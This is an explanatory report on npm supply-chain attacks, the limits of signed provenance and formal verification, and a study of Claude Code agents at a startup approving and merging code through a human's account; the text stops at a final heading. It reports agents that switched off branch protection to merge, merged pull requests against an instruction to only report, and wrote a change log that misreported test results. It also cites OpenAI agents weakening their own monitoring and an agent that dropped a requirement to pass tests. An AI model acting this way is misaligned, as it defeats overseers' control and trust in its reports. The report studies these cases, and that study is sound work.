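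Red Hat had protected the main branch, so the attacker couldn't push to it without a review but could still publish packages from other branches. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that npm checks the workflow's file name but not its branch. The attacker created new branches, each with a fake workflow under the expected file name, and npm accepted the packages these workflows published. The branches that BoostSecurity recovered had existed for 1 to 73 seconds.

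Unlike TanStack's, this provenance contained evidence of the attack. It listed temporary branches such as `oidc-61fff775`, and the record is still in Sigstore's public log. Customers would have rejected the packages if they required the branch to be `main`, but not if they checked only the repository.

The attacker stayed active for at least nine and a half hours and also added malicious files to the project's existing branches. Some of these files would run when a developer opened the branch in a code editor or started a coding agent such as Claude Code there. Removing the packages from npm did not remove these files from the branches.

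**AsyncAPI.** On 14 July, an attacker stole the access token of a bot that managed the repositories of AsyncAPI, another open-source project, by exploiting the type of trigger that had exposed TanStack. The attacker used the token to push malicious commits to branches from which the project published automatically. The project's ordinary release workflows then published the malicious packages with valid provenance, according to Microsoft's analysis of the attack (2026).

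AsyncAPI acknowledges that a fix for the vulnerable workflow already existed but nobody had merged it. The attacker also flooded the project with pull requests, which kept the maintainers busy and hid the one used in the attack.

**OpenAPI React Query Codegen** generates code that web applications use to exchange data with servers, and developers download it about 671,000 times a month. Anyone could get its release workflow to publish a test version by asking for one in a pull request comment, because the workflow didn't check who wrote the comment. On 28 August, an outsider opened a pull request and left the comment, and the workflow ran the proposed code in a job that was allowed to publish.

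SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) counts ten malicious versions and quotes the maintainer's note on the fix, which confirms this account. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. The attacker published five of them after a researcher publicly reported the attack, the first of these less than a minute later. The maintainer removed the comment trigger almost three hours after the first malicious version appeared.

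On 9 September, someone used a maintainer's account to push malware called **GHAPPIER** directly to the main branch of dforge-mcp, an npm package. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the findings of the security company CloudSEK, which suspects that malware on a developer's computer had given the attacker access. The maintainer had not published an account of the attack when CloudSEK reported it.

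The attacker made every push to the main branch start the release workflow, then rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's help. The second malicious version was the package's latest release for about 36 minutes. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm. The account had permission to do everything the attacker did.

Neither Build Level 3 nor an independent rebuild would have stopped this attack, because the malware was in the commit. Requiring a second person's approval for changes to the main branch might have stopped it. For this reason, SLSA recommends that customers check Source Track attestations alongside build provenance. Few npm projects with only one maintainer could supply these attestations at the highest level, which requires two people.

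### The weak points of trusted publishing

These attacks exposed two gaps in trusted publishing. First, it authorizes a whole workflow run instead of a particular release. TanStack points out that once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can get a token and publish without review.

The second is that permission to push code can become permission to publish. An attacker who stole a Red Hat maintainer's GitHub credential no longer needed an npm password. The security researcher Adnan Khan, quoted by BoostSecurity, said that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". A PAT, or personal access token, is a credential that lets a program act as a GitHub user.

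A protected environment can narrow the second gap. When setting up trusted publishing, the maintainer can name an environment that the workflow must use, and GitHub can then restrict that environment to protected branches. The environment field is optional. npm accepted releases from arbitrary branches, so BoostSecurity infers that Red Hat had left the field empty, although BoostSecurity couldn't see the settings. PyPI has the same optional field and also doesn't check the branch by itself. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* estimates that filling in the field takes about five minutes per package.

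This would have blocked the temporary branches at Red Hat. It would not have helped TanStack, where the release run was on the main branch, and would have done little against the GHAPPIER attacker, who could push directly to the main branch.

### What GitHub and npm changed

After the attack, TanStack removed the dangerous trigger and turned off its build caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It also planned to scan every pull request for unsafe workflow settings. GitHub, which owns npm, made broader changes between March and July 2026. Some apply automatically, and projects have to turn on the others, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026).

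Two automatic changes address the TanStack route:

- **Outside code.** GitHub's standard tool for fetching a repository's code into a workflow now refuses to fetch an outsider's code under the triggers that attackers most often exploit. A project can override this.
- **Build caches.** Runs that start from an untrusted trigger can read the cache but can't write to it. An outsider's pull request should therefore no longer be able to contaminate a release.

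The August attack happened after these changes. The new default didn't apply because the release workflow of OpenAPI React Query Codegen fetched the outsider's code with its own Git commands instead of GitHub's standard tool. The attack didn't need the cache because the outsider's code ran inside the release job.

Neither change affects an attacker who can already push to the repository, as at Red Hat or in the GHAPPIER case. The most relevant protection against such an attacker is staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A stolen workflow token alone is then not enough to release a package. BoostSecurity believes staged publishing would have stopped the Red Hat attack, but projects have to opt in.

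| Route | Closed by the automatic changes? | What staged publishing would add |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack: contaminated cache | Yes, unless another route to the cache remains | A maintainer would have to approve the unexpected releases |
| Red Hat: temporary branches | No | The same |
| AsyncAPI: stolen bot token | Possibly the theft of the token, but not its use | The same |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen: code run by the release job | No | The same |
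| GHAPPIER: push to the main branch | No | The same, unless the attacker also controlled the maintainer's second factor |

Staged publishing works best against releases that nobody expects. If an attacker altered the build of a planned release, the maintainer would be expecting the release and might well approve it. The approval would show that the maintainer wanted to publish a new version, but not that they had inspected the finished package.

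Other changes reduce the harm after a malicious package is already on npm. By default, version 12 of npm's command-line program no longer runs packages' installation scripts or downloads dependencies directly from Git repositories. The TanStack malware relied on such a download. But the GHAPPIER malware ran when a user started the program, not when they installed it, and SafeDep found that the August packages could run even with installation scripts turned off.

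Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing dependency updates, now waits three days before it proposes a new version. In the last two attacks, the malware was available for much less time. The August versions were gone from npm within about three hours, and the malicious GHAPPIER release was replaced even sooner. But the delay doesn't protect a developer who installs the latest version by hand instead of waiting for Dependabot.

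Some developers quoted by InfoQ consider these measures a poor substitute for signatures that package authors make on their own computers. npm has declined for a decade to add such signatures. Author signatures could have helped TanStack's users, because the attacker had no maintainer's signing key. Other developers replied that a compromised release process would sign the malicious packages too, as happened at SolarWinds.

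## Can any signed statement show how software will behave?

In the TanStack attack, every statement in the malicious packages' provenance was true, but none of them described what the packages did. A pipeline could also sign a statement about behavior, such as "this service never accepts more than 100 orders a minute from one customer". A customer who relies on that statement reasons as follows:

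1. The signature is valid, so someone used party P's key to sign statement X.
2. P controls its key, so P made the statement.
3. P is honest and competent, and was in a position to find out whether X is true.
4. Therefore X is true.

Cryptography supports only the first step. How well the third holds up depends on the subject of X. A build platform can observe which commit it fetched, and a code-hosting platform can observe which account approved a pull request. A claim about behavior is much broader. If *m*(*x*, *c*) is what program *m* does with input *x* under conditions *c*, the claim has the form:

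For every *x* and every *c*, *m*(*x*, *c*) is acceptable.

The conditions a program runs under include its configuration, the time and the other systems it contacts. No build platform or approver observes all of the program's runs under these conditions, and most of them haven't happened yet. Anyone who signs a claim about how the program will behave must have inferred it from other evidence, such as tests, an analysis or a proof, and the claim is only as reliable as that evidence.

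*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a pipeline rule that gives each source of evidence a fixed list of properties it can establish. The pipeline rejects any claim outside that list, even if the claim is signed. A test tool can't establish that a human authorized a change, and a list of components can't establish that the software meets its requirements. The proposal is a design with reference code, and Koch doesn't claim that it has been proven in production.

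Provenance still helps because, according to SLSA, it gives customers more reason to assume that an analysis of the source code also applies to the finished file. If the analysis missed a fault, the finished file will contain that fault too.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can inspect software and correctly report in every case whether it enforces the limit, so a customer can't always use one instead of relying on the signer. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

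The order limit can illustrate the proof. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a service refuses a customer's 101st order in a minute. Take any program Q and run it before a function that is known to enforce the limit:

```python
def handle(order):
    run(Q)
    return enforce_limit(order)
```

If Q finishes, the service refuses the 101st order. If Q runs forever, the service never answers anyone. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

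The theorem applies to a single procedure that must give the right answer for all programs. It doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is correct, or building tools that sometimes return "unknown". Strictly, it also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but a program with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 of them, too many to check one by one.

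### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A proof about source code applies to the finished file only if the compiler translated the code faithfully. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack that leaves no trace in any source code:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognizes the login program and adds a secret password to it.
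2. The attacker makes a second change, so that the compiler also recognizes its own source code and adds both changes to it.
3. The attacker compiles this compiler and installs the result.
4. The attacker restores the compiler's original source code.

From then on, compiling the login program's clean source code adds a backdoor, and compiling the compiler's own clean source code produces another compromised compiler. SUNSPOT had to swap a source file during each SolarWinds build, but Thompson's compiler wouldn't need to change any source file. Provenance would list the correct commit, and independent rebuilders who used the same compiler would get matching digests.

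David Wheeler, who recommended reproducible builds after SolarWinds, had earlier developed a partial defense called diverse double-compiling. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code and *T* an unrelated second compiler:

*A₁* = *s* compiled with *T*

*A₂* = *s* compiled with *A₁*

*H(A₂)* = *H(A)*?

*A₁* and *A* are different files because *T* translates code in its own way. But if *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, both should do the same things, and they should produce identical results when each compiles *s*. If *A* was originally produced by compiling *s* with itself, *A₂* should match *A* exactly. A hidden change in *A* that isn't in *s* would make the digests differ.

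The test requires a compiler that gives the same output every time. *T* may have faults, but it must not insert the same hidden change, so an attacker would have to compromise both compilers. Like reproducible builds, the test would not detect a backdoor written openly in *s*.

Compilers also mistranslate code when no attacker is involved. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines the consequences for zkVMs, systems that produce a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. If the compiler made a mistake, the proof can be valid for a program that behaves differently from the one its author wrote. To find realistic cases, the researchers gave a coding agent up to four hours for each known translation bug in LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, to look for a valid Rust program that triggered the bug. They kept only the cases the agent confirmed by running the program.

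### What 10,000 passing tests show

Testing the finished file avoids the compiler problem. Suppose that the service mishandles a fraction *p* of orders, and the company tests *n* orders drawn independently from real use. The chance that every test passes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

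The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

This is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, but it depends on the tests resembling real use, and an attacker can make sure they don't. Suppose someone hides a rule in the service that lifts the limit for any order containing a certain 128-bit code. The chance that 10,000 random codes include the right one is about 3 in 10^35. The bound remains correct for ordinary customers, who never send the code, but not for the attacker, who sends it every time. SUNBURST used time and place as its trigger instead of a code.

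The missing configuration value makes the bound wrong even without an attacker. Suppose the company had sent 10,000 different bursts of orders to its test server and the service had handled all of them correctly. In production, where `ORDERS_PER_MINUTE` is missing, the service would still fail on every burst. The tests varied the orders but always had that value set, so they sampled only one configuration. For *n* = 1, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, and even that assumes someone picked the configuration at random from those the service will meet.

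Most test suites aren't a random sample of real use. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such suites miss in code written by an agent. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 real issues in open-source Python projects, and 425 of its fixes passed all the hidden tests. AI auditors then looked for further tests that the project's own fix passed and the agent's fix failed. They found one for 134 of the 425, nearly a third. Some of these 134 fixes may differ from the project's only on points that the issue left open.

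An agent can also write code that passes the tests but no longer serves the program's purpose. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and the database still passed its tests.

### Signed test results and static analysis

An attestation can carry any claim, including evidence about behavior. The in-toto framework defines a format for test results, with fields for the outcome, the individual tests and the configuration. For the ordering service, with made-up values and simplified field names, a record might contain:

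```text
subject:          ordering-service image, sha256 b83e50f7…
predicate type:   test result
result:           PASSED
configuration:    test-server settings, sha256 5fa9d310…
passed tests:     refuses_sixth_order_when_limit_is_5
```

If the company trusts the test platform, the signed statement shows that the listed test passed on this image with these settings. Under Koch's rules, the pipeline would reject results from an outdated policy, and one pass couldn't outweigh a failure on the same claim.

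The configuration field could have exposed the missing limit if the deployment policy had compared the tested settings with the production settings. But the policy couldn't require every setting to match, because each server needs its own passwords and addresses. Someone would have to decide which settings must match, and would have to think of including `ORDERS_PER_MINUTE`.

Static analysis examines a program without running it, and can cover every input. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses it on small add-ons called eBPF programs. Before the kernel accepts one, an analyzer checks that it stays within its permitted memory and finishes on all inputs. No analyzer can settle every case, so this one rejects programs it cannot verify.

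*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the analyzer rejects. The program writes two blocks of data, one after the other, into a space of 800 bytes. The first block takes up *u* bytes and the second takes up at most the remaining 800 − *u*, so the data always fits. The analyzer tracks a separate range for each number, 0 to 800 in both cases, but doesn't record that the two numbers add up to 800. It adds the maximums, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

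If the analyzer accepts a program, that is strong evidence that the program is memory-safe, but a memory-safe program can still block the wrong network traffic. For the order limit, a different analyzer could warn that `limit` may be empty and that the service then skips the check. It couldn't determine whether this was a mistake, since many programs deliberately treat a missing limit as "no limit".

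### Code that carries its own proof

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the producer sends a proof along with the program and the recipient runs a checker on the proof. The recipient doesn't need to know or trust the producer, because a sound checker rejects any false proof.

Researchers have applied the idea to the Linux analyzer. When it can't establish a safety condition *C* on a path that the program takes under condition *P*, it writes down the formula

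*P* ∧ ¬*C*

which means "the program takes this path and the access is unsafe". If no values can make the formula true, the access is safe. A separate program outside the kernel searches for a proof of this, and the kernel only has to check it. For the 800-byte example, the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. Its central step is that *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800, the connection that the analyzer had lost.

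The kernel's security then depends on the checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing checker of about 5,000 lines. For some proof steps, it accepted the sender's conclusion without checking it, and the researchers showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It rejected the forgeries, accepted 16 valid proofs that the old checker had rejected, and ran 1.3 times as fast. Its guarantee still assumes that the C compiler works correctly and that the kernel generates the right formula.

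### Proofs written by AI

Proving larger programs correct used to take too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would change this and that proofs should replace human review of AI-generated code. On this view, it doesn't matter if a model makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

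Agents now write such proofs for widely used software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how it worked:

1. The libraries already had fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The project used 239 of them.
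2. The pipeline compiled each harness and its library into one program, with extra checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
3. It automatically generated a theorem stating that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB.
4. Claude wrote a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program called Rocq checked it.
5. When Claude found a real bug, it changed the library and proved the theorem for the new version.

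The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. Within the 64 MB limit, no secret input can crash a program that has such a proof. The theorem applies to machine code, so it covers whatever the compiler added. But a backdoor that opens with a secret password doesn't crash the program, so a program containing one could still satisfy the theorem.

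The proofs apply to programs compiled for one type of processor, RISC-V. Someone who compiles the same library for another processor runs a different file and has to trust the compiler again. Even on RISC-V, the result relies on Rocq, the compiler that built it, and accurate models of the processor and Linux.

A larger gap is that a harness uses a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues describe a function that reads data in pieces. The harness opens a 64-byte file, reads from it once and closes it, which is safe. A normal program might read 40 bytes and then ask for another 40. Because of a bug, the second read continues 16 bytes past the end of the data. The library is therefore unsafe even though the theorem about the harness is true. For 29 libraries, the team has written harnesses that try every permitted order of calls. These harnesses are harder to prove, and the team has published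 them as a challenge for others.

This kind of proof wouldn't have found the missing order limit, because the service doesn't crash when it accepts too many orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bug" for a fault that breaks the unwritten rules of how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

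### What the specification leaves out

Proofs can cover more than crashes if someone writes down what the program should do. Lorica describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. This property is essential, but a program that left every file unchanged would have it too. A published standard can supply a fuller specification, though few business rules have one. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to the standard for its format.

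Without a good specification, the word "verified" can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs written for a set of simple tasks. Of those accepted, only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a separately defined specification, and 94.7% had no guarantee about their output. The method's instructions hadn't called for one, so the figures don't show what the model could have done. The 1.9% also excludes useful guarantees written directly into the program.

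A specification can also be too weak. In another of the paper's examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Agents find it easier to meet a specification than to write one. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, giving Claude a correct formal specification raised the share of issues it fixed from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other AI models. The rest usually failed because they covered only part of the behavior that the issue required.

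Meeting a given specification is still hard for large projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on 43 projects with 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. One specification required a new bank account to have a balance of zero. The best agent wrote code and complete proofs for 27 of the 43 projects. Agents could also prove that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code was wrong, which exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed.

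Some projects avoid writing a new specification by using an existing program as one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the old one. Applied to the ordering service, this method would produce a faster service that still accepts unlimited orders when the value is missing.

People therefore still have to read the specification, though they may be able to skip the proof. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), whose proofs Claude partly wrote, describes reading the specification as the human reviewer's remaining task. This can mean a lot of reading. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a mathematical theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. It also reports that in about 38 of 290 papers OpenAI released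 with code for the proof checker Lean, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

### Proving the order limit

Let *A* be the number of orders that the service accepts from one customer in any period of one minute. Two specifications look similar:

- ***S₁*:** if the configuration sets the limit to *L*, then *A* ≤ *L*.
- ***S₂*:** whatever the configuration, *A* ≤ 100.

*S₁* follows the structure of the agent's code, so an agent asked to specify its own work might well write it. It doesn't specify what happens when the value is missing. An attempt to prove *S₂* would fail immediately, because the service accepts the 101st order if `limit` is empty. The proof would also fail if someone had set `limit` to 900.

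Even *S₁* holds only under two assumptions. The function `recent_orders` must count correctly, and the service must finish processing one order before it starts the next. Suppose a customer has placed 99 orders in the past minute and two more arrive at the same moment. If two copies of the service each read a count of 99, both accept an order, and the total is 101. A proof that models the service as a single process wouldn't cover this case.

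| Evidence | What it would establish | Would it reveal the missing value? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's test | The service refused the sixth order in one run with a limit of 5 | No |
| Static analysis | `limit` can be empty | Possibly, as a warning |
| Proof that the service never crashes | No covered input causes a crash | No |
| Proof of *S₁* | The limit works whenever it is set, under the two assumptions | No |
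| Attempted proof of *S₂* | Nothing, as the proof fails | Yes |

The company could fix the code by making the service exit at startup unless the value is between 1 and 100, and by counting and accepting each order in a single step that no other copy of the service can interrupt. It could then prove *S₂*, assuming the database that holds the count works correctly.

A signed statement that "this image satisfies *S₂*" would be evidence about behavior, but its strength would come from the proof. A customer who had the image, the specification and the proof could run the checker and ignore the signature. Without the proof, the customer would have to trust that the signer had run the checker on the right specification.

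### What changes after signing

*S₂* covers every configuration, but most evidence applies only to some of them. The company could also sign the production settings and start the image only with settings it had approved. This would prevent unnoticed changes, but someone could still approve settings that lack a value. SLSA lists a related threat, customers leaving the default password in place, among those it doesn't address.

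Remote services can change without any action by the company. Suppose `recent_orders` gets its number from a separate counting service, and an update makes that service return 0 when overloaded. The limit then disappears at busy times, although the image and its settings have not changed. A proof therefore has to make assumptions about the service's answers. Ma and colleagues tested such assumptions by running the real functions on many inputs, but the results apply only to the version tested.

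Koch proposes that each piece of evidence list what would invalidate it, such as a change to the environment, a tool or a model, and that the pipeline check the list again just before deployment. If the company deployed on Tuesday, this check would catch an update made to the counting service on Monday but not one made on Wednesday.

AI models add a further difficulty. A developer can sign a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, and the Open Source Security Foundation has published a format for doing so. As with any signed file, a recipient can detect a swapped or altered model. But the model's answer *y* depends on more than the weights *θ*:

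*y* ~ *p_θ*(*y* | input, instructions, tools)

An AI agent draws its answer from a range of possible ones. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. The agent's instructions and tools can also change while its weights stay the same.

Suppose the ordering company replaces its fixed limit with a model that classifies bursts of orders as genuine or not. The model could reject a burst at 10:00 and accept an identical one at 10:01. An engineer could change many of its decisions by editing its instructions, without affecting the signature on the weights. If the company rents the model from a provider over the internet, the company has no weights to check.

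Nobody has a formal specification of a genuine burst, so the company would have to rely on tests. If the model judged 10,000 randomly chosen past bursts correctly, its error rate on similar bursts would probably be below 0.03%. But a fraudster who learned what the model accepts would send bursts unlike those in the sample.

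## Who has approved a change when AI agents act through human accounts?

The company ordering the software can't prove most of what it will do, so it relies on a second person to look at each change. Under this rule, which companies call separation of duties, no one may both make a change and authorize it.

GitHub and GitLab compare accounts to check that someone other than the author approved a change. This works as long as each account represents one person. Shared logins and stolen passwords have always broken that assumption occasionally, but coding agents can break it many times a day because some developers let agents act through the developers' own accounts.

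Suppose that the engineer who reviews the order limit also uses an agent. At least four different things could happen:

| What happens | What GitHub records |
|---|---|
| The engineer reads the code and clicks "approve" | An approval from the engineer's account |
| The engineer reads the code and tells an agent to submit the approval | The same |
| An agent recommends approval, and the engineer agrees without reading the code | The same |
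| An agent reads the code, decides and approves, and the engineer finds out later | The same |

The four records are identical, although separation of duties depends on who made the decision.

### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. Manji is the company's technical lead and works with two other engineers. The company was preparing for an audit because clients had asked how it protected their confidential documents, and it wanted GitHub's records to show how every change had reached the product.

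Manji ran many sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in parallel. Each session was one run of the agent, with its own instructions and record of actions. One session assigned work and merged pull requests, another reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. They all used Manji's GitHub account, which also had permission to change the branch protection rules. The two engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own account.

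The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker and came from Manji's own account, but Manji inferred that an agent was responsible. This inference could be checked against saved transcripts for 342 of the 428, and in 330 cases the transcripts contained the agent's command to open the pull request.

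To find out who approved and merged changes, Manji searched about 2,200 transcripts for the relevant commands and matched each one to a GitHub event that followed within ten minutes, or within four hours for scripts that wait for tests. A manual check of 30 matches found one error. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so this evidence starts on 14 September.

The team began working under a review rule on 28 September. From then until the study ended, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, not counting those from a bot that updates dependencies. An agent session submitted each of these approvals. The account also made 317 of the 332 merges in that period, and Manji traced all but seven of these to agent sessions or their scripts.

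### Checking the exact revision

The rule required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of a check named `test`. GitHub was supposed to enforce both, but Manji also recomputed them for every merge from GitHub's stored records. Let *h* be the pull request's head commit and *t* the time of the merge. A merge passes if it meets two conditions:

1. Before *t*, an account other than the author's approved *h*. This must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and nobody may have dismissed it.
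2. Among all runs of `test` on *h* that started before *t*, the most recent one succeeded and finished before *t*.

An approval of an earlier revision doesn't count, and neither does a test that passes after the merge. The calculation retrieves every attempt at the test, because GitHub returns only the latest by default and a rerun could hide an earlier result.

After 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because a later commit had changed the head. Dismissed approvals stay visible in a pull request's history, so anyone counting approvals from an export has to leave them out.

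The results, again without the dependency bot, were:

| Period and destination | Merges | Valid approval | Passing check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

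During the setup period, administrators could merge without approval, and most merges had none. From 3 October, GitHub enforced both conditions on the main branch, so the perfect score from that date shows that branch protection worked. The calculation was more useful for finding merges that GitHub's rules had not covered.

### Why the deciders are unknown

Of the 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October, 192 had a valid approval from one of the two engineers' accounts. The other 71 (27%) had only an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried an agent's marker, so agents had built the change and submitted its approval, but GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work.

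Manji had made some of the decisions on those 71 changes personally and told a session to submit the approval. Manji had left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically, and kept no record of which were which. The transcripts contain the session's review and the command it issued, but don't show whether Manji had read the code. Because nobody can now work out how many of the approvals were a person's decision, Manji counts the decider as unknown for all 71.

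Agents may also have submitted some of the approvals for the other 192 merges, so that figure is not a reliable count of human decisions. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers to check. One engineer described using review agents that read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and the draft before posting the review. A person still makes the decision, but leaves much of the reading to the agents.

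Even when the approver is known, the recorded approval can differ from what that person decided. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that the software would otherwise accept as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. GitHub's rule counts an approval regardless of any condition in the accompanying text.

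Colleagues can't always tell who prepared a change. Manji asked the engineers whether they knew if a person or an agent had prepared a pull request opened from someone else's account, and they answered 2 and 3 on a five-point scale of agreement. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that respondents' willingness to review AI-written changes depended partly on whether an identifiable person would take responsibility after the merge.

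### Sessions that changed the rules

Because Manji's account could administer branch protection, any session that used it could suspend the rule it was working under. The transcripts contain several cases:

- On 25 September, one session extended the review rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed this setting. It and the agents it had started merged nine pull requests as administrators before restoring the setting.
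- On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later.
- From 30 September, during an emergency security repair, scripts repeatedly turned off the rule for administrators just before a merge and turned it back on afterwards.

Manji describes the cases from 29 September onward as deliberate exceptions, and the company had recorded the emergency, so they are not evidence that agents defied their instructions. They do show that a rule gives little protection against an account that can switch it off for ten seconds. Every protection change in the transcripts came from an agent session, but the transcripts couldn't have captured changes someone made on GitHub's website.

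The current settings show none of these changes, and the company's GitHub plan didn't include programmatic access to the audit log. Manji therefore reconstructed the history from the transcripts and an internal change log, which agents had helped write and which contained errors.

On 1 October, for example, the log wrongly listed four merges as having passed their tests. The emergency exception had turned off GitHub's enforcement, leaving the merge script as the only check. After someone or something reran a failed job, the script read a summary status for the pull request instead of the result of `test` on the head commit. It treated the tests as passed and merged all four changes. `test` had run and failed on three of them, and had not started on the fourth before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the failure doesn't show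 that the four changes were faulty. The company has since changed the script to read the specific check.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that two agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

An agent at Bashi AI also acted against an explicit instruction on 19 August. A session had started it for research and told it to report back without taking any action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. The transcripts no longer exist, so this account relies on an incident record written that day.

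The branch protection in force since October would stop such an agent from merging an unapproved change into the main branch. The agent could still merge an approved change, regardless of its instructions, because Manji's account has permission to do so.

Manji responded to mistakes by writing standing rules for later sessions. Of 45 rules written between 21 September and 8 October, three had a technical control to enforce them and seven had a partial one. The other 35 were only text, so they could affect a session only if it received the file. An AI model helped classify the rules, and no second person checked the classification.

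### Seven merges in 58 seconds

The company's rules protected only the main and production branches. Agents often split a large change into a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the branch of the one below. Only the bottom pull request merges into the main branch, so the rules didn't apply to the others.

Agents had prepared a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests. On 14 October, one engineer approved all eight within ten minutes and wrote a review for each. The session in charge of merging then merged the upper seven with a single command, from the top down, in 58 seconds.

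Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, which gave that pull request a new head. By the time the command reached it, its approval named an old revision and its tests hadn't run on the new one. The second pull request from the top shows the order of events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:05–17:15 | The engineer approves the stack |
| 17:16:47 | The session merges the top pull request into the second, changing the second one's head |
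| 17:16:56 | The session merges the second pull request into the third |
| 17:27:29 | The tests start on the revision that the session has already merged |

Six of the seven merges failed Manji's calculation for this reason. The tests on all six later passed.

The combined change, 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, then had to enter the main branch through the bottom pull request, where branch protection applied. GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval, the engineer approved the new revision, the tests passed, and the session merged the pull request.

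The company's policy allowed all of this, and checking only the combined change is a reasonable design. But the history is misleading because GitHub attributes all seven quick merges to Manji. The history also can't show whether the engineer examined the combined change as closely as its parts. A person running the same command would have merged them just as fast, but agents routinely ran such commands at Bashi AI.

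### How much one company can show

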